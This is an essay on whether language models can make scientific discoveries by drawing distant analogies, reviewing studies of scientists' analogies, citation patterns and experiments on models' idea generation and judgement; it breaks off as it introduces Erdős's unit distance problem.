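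In later training, developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it reason at length in writing, and reinforce the attempts that reach the right answer, even if the reasoning would be unlikely in human text. An explanation based on this training fits the timing of the discoveries, and the large number in mathematics, better than one based on breadth. In an early 2025 comment on Wyeth's post, Anthony C argued that knowledge isn't what makes original work achievable, and that nobody had yet given a model the years of guidance and feedback that turn a talented student into a researcher. He added that most people would also fail Wyeth's test.

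### General agency, or a loop that proposes and checks

None of this yet shows that the missing part is general agency. A program that feeds a model two new facts every minute removes the need for a person to prompt it, but the program is just a timer and has no goals.

FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published four months after Patel's question, shows how much a simple loop can do. One of its problems was to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three lie on a line. A language model wrote short programs for building such sets. An ordinary program ran and scored each one, and the system gave the best back to the model as examples to improve on. After millions of attempts, the loop found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The problem was not especially important, but the result was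 new, and no part of the system chose a goal or planned ahead.

However, the people who built FunSearch had chosen the problem and written the program that scored the answers. No such program exists for Patel's example of a medical cure. Somebody must decide which of many plausible ideas deserves a trial, find patients, and work out what to do if the result is odd. The Alvarez team's iridium measurements failed to date the clay, and the team made its discovery by dropping the original question for a better one. A program that scored each measurement on how well it dated the clay would have rejected the iridium measurements.

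People who replied to Demski disagreed about whether models could learn to pose problems for themselves. One argued that they would, because a model training on very hard mathematics will fail until it learns to try simpler cases and related questions, and some of the answers will be new results. Another objected that an ability doesn't appear just because it would be useful; otherwise evolution would have given animals telepathy. The first argument now looks right, at least in mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the fifty-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture in under an hour by dividing the work among 64 copies of itself.

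Breaking a large goal into smaller ones is a kind of agency that FunSearch didn't need. But working for an hour on a conjecture that mathematicians supplied takes much less agency than choosing and pursuing goals for years in an open-ended setting. For problems that people have already posed and can check easily, systems in 2023 seem to have needed better reasoning inside a loop rather than general agency.

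The case for agency is stronger where tests are slow and the question may need to change. Even there, the work can be divided among a scientist who chooses the disease, a model that proposes and ranks the treatments, and a hospital that runs the trial. A person would still have to notice an odd result that nobody had asked about. Patel was asking for this ability, and Gick and Holyoak's students mostly lacked it too.

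## How much discovery depends on distant knowledge

The case for general knowledge is weaker if scientists rarely use distant analogies, and famous anecdotes can't show how often they do. A better method is to record scientists' analogies as they make them. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar did this in the 1990s and reported the results in *How scientists think*.

### Analogies in laboratory meetings

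Dunbar spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He found that many new ideas came up at their weekly meetings, where one scientist presented recent work and the others questioned it. Two coders independently went through 16 of these meetings, four from each laboratory, and found 99 analogies. They counted a comparison only if a scientist used it to explain or change an idea, not if somebody just said that one thing was like another.

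Of the 99 analogies, 40 had a source and target in the same organism, 57 had a source in a different organism, and two had a source outside biology. In one of those two, a scientist compared a method of copying DNA to a monkey typing Shakespeare to explain that a result could have come about by chance. Scientists used almost half of the analogies, including both from outside biology, to explain something, usually a point about methods. They used another 31 to design an experiment or fix one that had gone wrong, and 23 to form a hypothesis.

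The hypotheses usually came from other organisms. Someone studying a gene in malaria might learn that clams have a similar gene with a known function, and guess that the malaria gene does the same thing. In 31 of the 57 analogies between organisms, the scientists found the source by having a computer compare the gene's sequence with those in a database. They didn't need to know anything about the other organism beforehand, because the program did the retrieval that people find so difficult. This works because biologists record every gene in the same four-letter code.

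One laboratory made a discovery while Dunbar was recording. A researcher there had expected one type of immune cell to go to the heart and another to go to the joints, but both types turned up in both places. The group worked out that entering an organ and starting a disease there must be separate processes, though everyone had assumed they were one. They used several analogies, all of them biological. Dunbar asked the researcher at intervals from a week to nine months later how they had made the discovery, and the researcher never mentioned the analogies from the meeting. If scientists generally forget analogies from within their own field, their memoirs will make distant analogies look more important than they were.

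Dunbar concluded that distant analogies are not an important part of contemporary science, but his sample is too small to show that they are unimportant for new hypotheses. If one in fifteen of the analogies behind new hypotheses came from outside biology, a sample of 23 would still contain none about one time in five, since (14/15)²³ ≈ 0.20. Scientists may also have their stranger ideas alone and bring only the results to a meeting.

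Saner and Schunn (1999), in *Analogies Out of the Blue*, repeated the exercise in a psychology department. They compared five laboratory meetings, where people discussed unfinished research, with three formal talks by established researchers. About 80% of the analogies in both settings came from within psychology. In the formal talks, speakers used 71% of the analogies from outside psychology to support a point or draw a conclusion, rather than merely mentioning them. In the laboratory meetings, people used none of the outside analogies this way.

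This fits the suspicion that scientists add distant analogies afterwards to persuade an audience. However, judging from the percentages, only about seven analogies in each setting came from outside psychology, so the comparison is roughly five out of seven against none out of seven. The speakers and topics also differed. A stronger study would follow the same projects from the first meeting to the final lecture.

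### Distant ideas and people from distant fields

Observing laboratory meetings shows where scientists' analogies come from, but not whether the few distant ones are better. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, studied this question on OpenIDEO, a website where people propose solutions to social and environmental problems. Contributors first post "inspirations", such as descriptions of how somebody solved a similar problem. They then post proposals and cite the inspirations they used. A panel of experts shortlists the best proposals based on novelty and usefulness.

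The researchers analysed 707 proposals from 12 contests. The experts had shortlisted 110 of these proposals. To measure how distant each inspiration was from the problem, the researchers used a program that described every text as a mixture of 400 topics and compared the inspiration's mixture with the problem's. For a contest about electronic waste, an earlier recycling scheme was a near source, while an observation about how people become attached to their possessions was a distant one. The program's scores agreed with the average human judgement slightly better than any two judges agreed with each other.

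Proposals with more distant sources did worse. For each standard deviation increase in the average distance of a proposal's sources, the odds of making the shortlist fell by about a third, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a half. Proposals with the most distant sources did about as well as those that cited no source at all. The pattern was similar in all 12 contests. Chan and colleagues point out that some good ideas came from distant sources, and that people may not notice or cite everything that influenced them. Designing a campaign to recruit bone marrow donors is also very different from explaining a natural phenomenon.

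Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Many lasted an hour or less, which may be too short to turn a distant idea into something useful, and many had 12 or fewer people per group. Studies of combining unrelated concepts have also had mixed results. One interpretation, mentioned by Chan and Schunn (2015), is that distant combinations make ideas more novel but not more creative, since a creative idea also has to work.

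A study of another kind of contest seems to contradict the OpenIDEO result. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani (2010) studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies judged entries without knowing who had sent them. Solvers were more likely to win the further their field was from that of the problem.

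But Jeppesen and Lakhani measured how far the solver's own field was from the problem, while Chan and colleagues measured how far the source of the idea was from it. A chemist who solves a biological problem with ordinary chemistry is an outsider to biology but an expert in the field the idea comes from. Chan and colleagues suggest that such expertise may spare the solver the work of understanding an unfamiliar field and may help to weed out superficial comparisons. They also suggest that outsiders may see the problem differently or be less attached to the usual solutions. If so, the outsiders' advantage would not come from distant knowledge.

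The InnoCentive problems were unusual too. Companies tended to post problems that their own scientists had failed to solve, so somebody had probably already tried the obvious ideas from nearby fields. Scientists also chose which problems to enter, and a person from a remote field has little reason to enter without a promising idea. The result is good evidence that outsiders can help when specialists are stuck, but not of how often specialists get stuck. InnoCentive also offered a way around the problem of retrieval. Companies didn't have to guess which field a solution would come from, because thousands of people each checked whether they already knew something useful.

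### Unusual references in highly cited papers

Publication records cover far more of science than any set of recordings or contests. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers to see whether those that cite unusual combinations of journals have more influence. They decided what was unusual as follows:

1. List every pair of works in a paper's references, and note which two journals they appeared in.
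2. Count how often each pair of journals occurs in the references of all papers published that year.
3. Shuffle the citations between papers at random, keeping the number that each paper gives and receives, and count again. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones:

z = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose two journals appear together 40 times, while the shuffled versions give an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Then z = (40 − 100) / 20 = −3, so the pair is rarer than expected by chance. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

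A paper with many references has many pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper by the median z-score of its pairs, which describes the typical ones, and the 10th percentile, which describes the most unusual ones. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years.

| Typical pairs of journals | Most unusual pairs | Share of papers that became hits |
|---|---|---|
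| More conventional than in most papers | Rarer than chance | 9.11% |
| More conventional than in most papers | Not rarer than chance | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | Rarer than chance | 5.33% |
| Less conventional | Not rarer than chance | 2.05% |

So the most successful papers were very conventional apart from a few unusual combinations. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reproduces this result with a different database and finds that it holds from decade to decade. But researchers still disagree about how novelty relates to influence in general. According to *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026), some think moderately novel papers attract the most attention.

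Unusual combinations improve a paper's chances of being highly cited, but most highly cited papers don't have the most successful mixture. Only 6.7% of papers had it, so even with their high success rate they made up only about 12% of highly cited papers. About half of the highly cited papers were conventional ones without the unusual pairs.

An unusual pair of journals also doesn't necessarily indicate a distant analogy. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* are much closer to each other than plumbing is to electricity. A scientist may cite a paper from another field to borrow its data or statistical method, without drawing an analogy. Reference lists also leave out everyday experience, such as de Mestral finding burrs on his dog, which gave him the idea for Velcro.

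### Surprising ideas and surprising audiences

In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) separated the novelty of a paper's contents from the novelty of its contexts, which measures based on journal pairs combine. Contents are the paper's subjects and methods, which they took from standard keywords, and contexts are the journals it cites. They analysed nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents.

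Instead of comparing papers with random shuffles, they built a model that uses past papers to predict which combinations will appear next year. It expects a combination h to appear more often if its items belong together and are popular:

λₕ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × (Π_i r_i)

Here λₕ is the expected number of papers with that combination, θ_id is the probability that item i belongs to topic area d, and r_i is the item's popularity. Suppose there are only two topic areas, medicine and astronomy. "Heart valve" has a probability of 0.9 of belonging to medicine and 0.1 of belonging to astronomy. The probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for "blood clot", and 0.05 and 0.95 for "supernova". The first part of the formula gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for heart valves with blood clots, and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 for heart valves with supernovae. If all three items are equally popular, a paper that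 combines heart valves with supernovae is much more surprising than one that combines them with blood clots.

The model distinguished real combinations of keywords from random ones more than 95% of the time, which suggests that most research stays close to earlier work. But among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely as a random paper to be in the top 10% for citations, and those with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both ways reached the top 10%.

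Shi and Evans also compared possible sources of surprise, such as an author who has worked in an unusual mixture of fields or a team whose members come from different fields. The best predictor of success was an "expedition", in which scientists from one field publish in a journal whose readers belong to a distant one. Papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. This resembles the InnoCentive result, but the researchers could study only papers that had passed peer review. If journals reject most outsiders and accept only their best work, published outsiders will look exceptionally good. Among patents, expeditions had no significant relationship with success.

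Findings about physics seem to conflict. Shi and Evans found that expeditions were even more strongly associated with success in physics than in biomedicine. But a summary on the website Information Matters describes a study in which interdisciplinary papers generally received more citations than others, except in fields such as physics and chemistry. A possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that physicists gain from applying their expertise to a new audience's problems but not from citing a wide range of fields.

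### Whether the most cited papers are the discoveries

Citations measure how much other scientists use a paper, which may have little to do with whether it reports a discovery. One of the fifteen most cited papers of all time introduced a computer program for searching protein and DNA databases. Shi and Evans place it in the 97th percentile for the novelty of its contexts but only the 15th for the novelty of its contents. The program was very useful and drew on several fields, but it was not itself a surprising finding about biology.

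They also found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had very novel contents but less novel contexts than average. They think this is because the people who award prizes undervalue work that crosses the boundaries of their field, but the data also fit another explanation, that the most important discoveries tend to combine ideas in new ways within one field.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, used a measure that is meant to be closer to discovery. It gives a high score to a paper if later authors cite it without also citing the works it built on:

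D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, then D = (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.4. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, because it made earlier proposals obsolete. The 2001 draft of the human genome, which extended existing knowledge, scores −0.005.

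Li and colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that papers with more unusual combinations of journals had lower scores. This was true in different fields and periods, and even between the preprint and published versions of the same paper. Papers with high scores usually replaced a leading idea on their own topic, while papers with unusual combinations usually applied a leading idea elsewhere. They also cite a study of 230,000 physics papers by Fontana and colleagues, in which two common measures of novelty were not strongly connected with Nobel Prize-winning work.

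The measure has its own problems. If a paper cites many well-known works from several fields, later authors have more chances to cite one of them too, which lowers the paper's score regardless of its content. A paper can also change the direction of research without making older work obsolete. *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026) reports that unusual combinations of references tend to precede papers that move away from the original subject.

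Li and colleagues use Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers as an example of a great discovery from within a field. Its seven references are all to ordinary works of mathematics and logic. But Turing reached his definition of computation by comparing a machine to a person doing sums on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book. This key comparison came from everyday life, so an analysis of his references could not detect it.

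### Why people stay close to what they know

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Dunbar counted steps in scientists' daily work and the citation studies looked only at finished papers. Scientists can use nearby analogies in nearly all their daily work while a small minority of papers gain a lot from an unusual combination. A discovery may take hundreds of ordinary steps, such as fixing an experiment, and only one that needs an idea from another field.

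Scientists may also stay close to their own fields because learning others takes too much time and effort. The economist Benjamin Jones, who worked with Uzzi on the study of journal pairs, wrote in 2009 that the burden of knowledge grows with each generation. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and specialists then need to work in teams. Jones found all three trends in data on inventors. By 2013, according to Uzzi and colleagues, one database was adding more than 1.4 million articles a year. Someone who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to get through one year's articles.

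Teams seem to recover some of the lost breadth. Uzzi and colleagues found unusual combinations of references in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of papers by one author. The teams' other references were as conventional as those of single authors.

If Jones is right, distant analogies are rare partly because any one person can learn so little, so a language model might find distant ideas useful more often than human scientists do. But it would not necessarily succeed as often as the unusual papers did, because experts had already discarded the combinations they thought worthless before writing those papers, and reviewers had rejected others.

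## Whether language models find distant analogies on their own

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 several kinds of analogy puzzle. One kind used strings of letters, such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become?" GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of the puzzles.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell doubted that this ability was general, since the ordinary alphabet appears so often in training data. In 2024 they published altered puzzles, some of which used a rearranged alphabet. If the alphabet begins x y l k w, for example, replacing the last letter of x y l k with the next one gives x y l w. People did about as well as on the original puzzles, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also tested counting through a list, which these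 models did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run short programs to do the counting, it performed about as well as people.

In 2025 Sam Musker and colleagues reported that more advanced models matched people on several new kinds of analogy, although distracting details affected people and models differently. Those models are out of date too. Language models now prove mathematical conjectures, so they can probably solve analogy problems that use a rearranged alphabet.

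In all these puzzles, though, whoever writes the question supplies both the source and the target, while a scientist usually has only the target. A correct answer shows that a model can map one onto the other, which Gick and Holyoak's students could also do once they had a hint.

A model with very broad knowledge could still fail to find useful distant analogies, for at least three reasons. It might not retrieve distant sources at all, it might keep returning to the same few, or it might produce many varied ideas but be unable to tell the good ones from the bad. The reason matters because a program that supplies random sources could make up for poor retrieval but not for poor judgement.

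### Giving people and models a distant source

If models can't retrieve distant sources, they should do better when given one. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* with 140 people and seven models. Some people saw an everyday product and a randomly chosen source, such as a backpack and a cactus. They described a property of the source and turned it into a new feature for the product. The others saw only the product and had to think of something its users needed. The models did both tasks.

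After a model had rewritten all 2,800 ideas in the same style, about a thousand other people rated them from 1 to 5. The random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's on both tasks, but the source did not raise their originality on average across all the models. But for the two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it raised originality by 0.12 points in the more distant half of the pairings and by 0.24 in the most distant tenth.

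Liu and colleagues suggest that models already come up with moderately distant ideas without help, so only a very remote source adds anything. They also point out that broad knowledge can't be the whole explanation. If the best models simply came up with more ideas on their own, a remote source should have helped them less than it helped the others. The best models may instead have been better at using a source once given one.

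People and models also borrowed different features of the source. Asked to design a car inspired by a pickle, many people suggested green paint with bumps, while a model suggested tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches and prevent rust. For the cactus backpack, people proposed thorns to deter thieves, and a model proposed spines that collect drinking water from the air. In Gentner's terms, people mostly carried over attributes, while the models carried over relations. Effort alone doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers told several models to answer like a lazy person, the models gave shorter answers but still mostly borrowed how the source worked. When told to answer like an artist who notices how things look, the models suggested green cars.

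This is fairly good evidence that models can map a distant source onto a problem, but the first author alone scored what each of the 1,400 ideas had borrowed. The human participants were also members of the public, and experts may think more like the models did. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that asked people to complete the sentence "a floating balloon is like...". Novices tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite, while geoscientists named other cases of something light rising through something denser, such as warm water in a cold sea.

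All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. The results for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that newer models would make better use of a remote source, but the experiment did not include any.

### Returning to the same few fields

The raters judged each product idea separately, so they wouldn't have noticed if a model kept making the same suggestion. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) note in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* that most evaluations of models' research ideas also assess ideas individually. A model could do well on such a test and still be of little use to a scientist who wants fifty different suggestions.

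Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) looked directly for repetition in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*. They had ten models write ten analogies for each of several hundred sentences, mostly very short stories and metaphors. Five were large commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and five were small models that anyone can download. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then grouped each set of ten analogies by the field they drew on. People checked a tenth of the groupings and agreed with 95% of those they checked.

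With a plain request, the small models typically drew ten analogies from about two fields. When the prompt asked them to be "as creative and diverse as possible" in their choice of field, most of them used about three. Grok 4.5, the most varied of all ten models, averaged 3.5. The models also repeated themselves on individual sentences. One kept returning to books and quiet rivers for a sentence that began "Don't judge a person".

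Analogies also tended to get worse as they became more varied. On the short stories, asking for diversity raised the number of fields that Meta's small Llama 3.1 model used from 2.10 to 3.24, but lowered the average quality of its analogies from 4.66 to 4.18 out of 5. (These ratings also came from GPT-4o-mini, which might rate analogies higher just because they are familiar.) Developers can also make a model choose its words more randomly. One way of doing this raised Llama's score for varied wording from 0.36 to 0.58, but the number of fields rose only from 2.10 to 2.18.

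Asking several models may not help much either. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues measured how similar the models' writing was, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of text are practically indistinguishable. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, scored 0.72, though some other pairs were less alike.

These results probably exaggerate the problem. Each prompt asked for a single analogy and did not list the model's earlier answers, so the model had no way to avoid repeating itself. If someone asked ten people the same question separately, many might also say "book". The researchers had no human comparison group, and they used everyday sentences rather than scientific problems.

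A second experiment did use scientific problems. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) gave 50 problems from biomedical papers to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model suggested 50 solutions to each problem. In one version of the task, the models first had to choose other fields and look for solutions there. Even then, the 150 suggestions for a typical problem came from only seven or eight differently named fields.

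The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a set contains:

V = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of how similar each answer is to every other, divided by the number of answers. If 150 answers fall into two equal groups, identical within each group and completely different between groups, two of the eigenvalues are ½ and the rest are zero, so V = exp(ln 2) = 2. The models' 150 solutions scored 5.8 on average when the prompt only asked for solutions, and 8.3 when it asked for solutions from other fields. The models did retrieve distant sources, but mostly the same ones.

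### Prompting for relations first

Shen, Druckmann and Zou then tried a prompt based on structure-mapping theory. It works in two steps:

1. The model lists the important objects in the problem and the relations between them. It then finds a problem in another field with similar relations, and writes down which object corresponds to which. The prompt tells it to match objects by what they do and not by what they look like.
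2. The model searches the other field for a method that deals with those relations.

In one example, an implant slowly releases a cancer drug into the body. The model compared it to an underground tank that leaks chemicals into the soil. Healthy tissue corresponds to the water supply that engineers want to protect. In both cases, a chemical spreads from a fixed point through an uneven material while other processes carry it away. The analogy led the model to software that hydrologists use to predict how pollution spreads through groundwater.

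A fairly simple change of prompt raised the variety score for the solutions to about 16, and the models named roughly three and a half times as many fields as before. They had been given no new knowledge, so the earlier repetition came at least partly from retrieval rather than a lack of breadth.

The solutions were also newer. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read up to ten related papers and judged whether anyone had already applied that method to that problem. These are the shares it judged to be new:

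| Model | Asked for solutions | Asked for solutions from other fields | Asked for an analogy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

An unreasonable solution can easily be novel. Four biomedical AI researchers compared 50 pairs of solutions, each with one from the analogy prompt and one from the prompt that asked for other fields. They judged the analogy solution more novel 78% of the time. But they considered only 67% of the analogy solutions reasonable, compared with 86% of the others, and they often disagreed about which solutions were reasonable.

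It's harder to tell whether the models transferred the structure of a source or only its vocabulary. Shen, Druckmann and Zou had a model score how meaningful the matches between objects were, and the scores were similar for every prompt. When people compared high-scoring and low-scoring analogies, their choices matched the model's scores only 60% of the time, and they agreed with one another slightly less often than chance. The score is therefore a poor check on whether a model transferred structure.

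Implementing the suggestions is a better test. The researchers chose one promising suggestion for each of four problems and had an AI coding agent build it. One problem was to predict the effects of very short strands of genetic material, in which the same small pattern can do different things at different positions. The language model's analogy was to chess, where a knight is usually worth more in the middle of the board than in a corner. Chess programs store a value for each piece on each square, and blend one table for the opening with another for the endgame. The new method similarly blends one set of values for the ends of a strand with another for its centre. It improved a simple statistical model on five of six datasets when the data was split at random. Combined with an existing technique, it beat the best published result on two of the six.

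Another of the model's suggestions was a method that economists use to describe a population made up of several distinct groups. The analogy is that cells respond differently to the same drug, much as households respond differently to the same change in interest rates. When the researchers added the method to an existing program, the error in the predicted spread of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13, and the predictions of the average response stayed about as accurate.

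The analogies in these cases evidently carried over more than wording. But the researchers didn't build the solutions that the simpler prompts had produced, so we can't tell whether the analogies led to better methods or just different ones. In the strand problem, the question already asked how to take account of position, which made the comparison with chess easier to make. The 50 test problems also came from papers whose authors had reportedly solved them with an idea from another field, and a typical research problem may have no such solution.

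The prompt may produce analogies that are too distant. A model rated the new analogies as more distant than the original papers' analogies, which had worked. This fits the evidence from Zahn and colleagues that successful links tend to be less remote.

### Facts that appear only once

Prompts affect what a model retrieves, but its training may also determine how readily it proposes something that is not in its training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues studied this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) using "monofacts", facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

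Monofacts matter because statisticians use the things they have seen only once to estimate how much they haven't seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 in 100. In the same way, many monofacts in a collection of data suggest that many other facts are missing from it.

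Earlier work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this rule to explain why models make things up. A model whose confidence matches the data should expect to meet new statements about as often as the monofacts suggest, so it produces statements it hasn't seen, and most of those are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries also have to come from among the unseen statements. If we leave out corrections for miscalibration and limited data, their result is

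α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

D is the expected share of discoveries in the model's output, and μ is the share of monofacts in the training data. α and β are the lowest and highest probabilities that a plausible unseen statement is true. ρ is the share of the unseen statements produced by the model that aren't plausible. If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, then between 1% and 10% of the output should be discoveries. The researchers admit that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

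The theory also implies that a model will make mistakes along with discoveries. If each plausible statement has a 10% chance of being true, the model will produce about nine false statements for every discovery, and someone will then have to find the true one.

To test the theory, the researchers trained two fairly small models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, to propose the chemical formula of a material from a description of its properties. They made training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts (here, combinations of chemical elements that occurred only once in the set) ranged from none to all. They then counted how often the models gave the exact formula of a material that had entered a public database after the training data ended. The more monofacts a model had trained on, the more of these materials it found. The same was true of a second task, changing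 a DNA sequence to make it more or less active in certain cells. The number of monofacts still made a difference when every training set contained the same number of combinations of elements, so variety alone didn't explain the effect.

They next tested whether data from one field helps in another. A model trained only on the DNA task was much worse at finding materials, however many monofacts the DNA data contained. But when gpt-oss-20b trained on both kinds of data, it generally found more materials as the share of DNA monofacts rose. At the highest share, it did slightly better than a model trained on the materials data alone.

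Uzunoglu and colleagues didn't test why the DNA data helped only in combination with materials data. One explanation that fits their theory is that monofacts from any field make a model more likely to propose things it hasn't seen, but it can learn which unseen formulas are plausible only from materials data. The combined training also used twice as many examples, which may explain the small advantage over materials data alone, though not the upward trend.

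Both models' original training had already included a great deal of chemistry, but this wasn't enough for the task. They needed detailed knowledge of the target, as Darwin did. However, the task didn't require an analogy between DNA and crystals, and much larger models might transfer more from one field to another.

### What scientists think of the ideas

Variety is only useful if some of the ideas are good. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), Gu and Krenn asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck institutes to rate 4,451 research project ideas that GPT-4 generated as part of a system called SciMuse. Each idea was for a collaboration between the rater and another researcher, whose name the rater didn't see.

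The ideas received an average rating of 2.40 out of 5 for how interesting they were, and the most common rating was 1. But about a quarter received a 4 or 5, which is a decent share for ideas that take so little effort to produce.

Gu and Krenn also gave GPT-4 either a pair of concepts that another program predicted would lead to highly cited papers, a random pair of concepts, or just the titles of the two researchers' papers. The average ratings were 2.35, 2.45 and 2.41, respectively. As in the experiment with backpacks and cactuses, supplying a connection made no clear difference. The group leaders were less interested when the other researcher's work was further from their own. Distant combinations may be worse, or people may just prefer ideas about their own subject. Gu and Krenn say they can't tell which from their data.

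GPT-4 is now very old, so the researchers also compared it with GPT-5.2 and seven experienced PhD students in a small test. The students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access. Six group leaders rated the ideas without knowing their source. The students averaged 2.47, GPT-4 averaged 2.50 and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.58, which are too close to tell apart with so few ideas. At least with this prompt, GPT-5.2 was not obviously better than GPT-4 at interesting a scientist. The students weren't either, but ten minutes per idea is hardly enough time to test a person fairly.

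*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger survey that compared more models. The researchers contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They gave 26 language models the background and puzzle from each paper, without its hypotheses, and asked for new hypotheses. In total, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, each covering one idea's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and the scientist's willingness to adopt it.

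In the survey, ordinary chat models also proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, covered a wider range. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the chat models' repetition may no longer be typical. The researchers couldn't firmly conclude whether reasoning models' hypotheses were more or less varied than people's. All 26 models, including the two that could search the web, were less likely than people to suggest that something has no effect.

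The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. When deciding whether to adopt an idea, they gave its probability of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty. This may be sensible, since a failed experiment can waste a year, but it makes low ratings weak evidence against a distant analogy. Geologists asked in 1979 to rate the idea that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs would probably have given it a low rating.

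### Telling good ideas from bad

Scientists don't have time to read every suggestion themselves, so it matters whether models can do some of the sorting. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the ideas that the scientists had rated: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never rose above 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models rated nearly every idea a little above the middle of the rating scale, and telling them to use the extremes made little difference.

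Gu and Krenn got a somewhat better result by having GPT-4o compare ideas two at a time, with information about the group leader's research. When one idea had interested the group leader and another hadn't, GPT-4o's ranking put the interesting one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the older GPT-3.5 was 60%. Among the top five ideas in GPT-4o's ranking, about 46% had a rating of 4 or 5, nearly twice the share among all the ideas. Such a ranking could save a scientist a lot of reading, though more than half of its top recommendations would still be disappointing.

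Training helps as well. Bao and colleagues trained a modest model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings and tested it on pairs of ideas it hadn't seen. In biology, it picked the idea the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, and the one they thought more likely to be true 67% of the time. Two people reviewing the same conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. That task is different, but the comparison suggests that nobody should expect a judge of new ideas to be right much more often than this.

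These models were poor judges without special training, but the skill seems learnable. Most of the judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may already do better. Finding suitable training data is a harder problem. The ratings reflect what scientists expected rather than what later turned out to be true, including their preference for ideas close to their own. A model that learned to predict the ratings perfectly would tend to rate distant analogies lower, including those that would have worked.

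## What AI discoveries that crossed fields needed besides knowledge

In a few recent cases, an AI system has connected two fields, and people have not just rated the idea but confirmed that the connection works. In each case we can ask who chose the problem, who found the link, who kept working on it and who checked the result. If a model's broad knowledge is enough without general agency, people or fairly simple programs should have been able to supply everything besides that knowledge.

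### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because nearly every point has one neighbour to its right and another above it.

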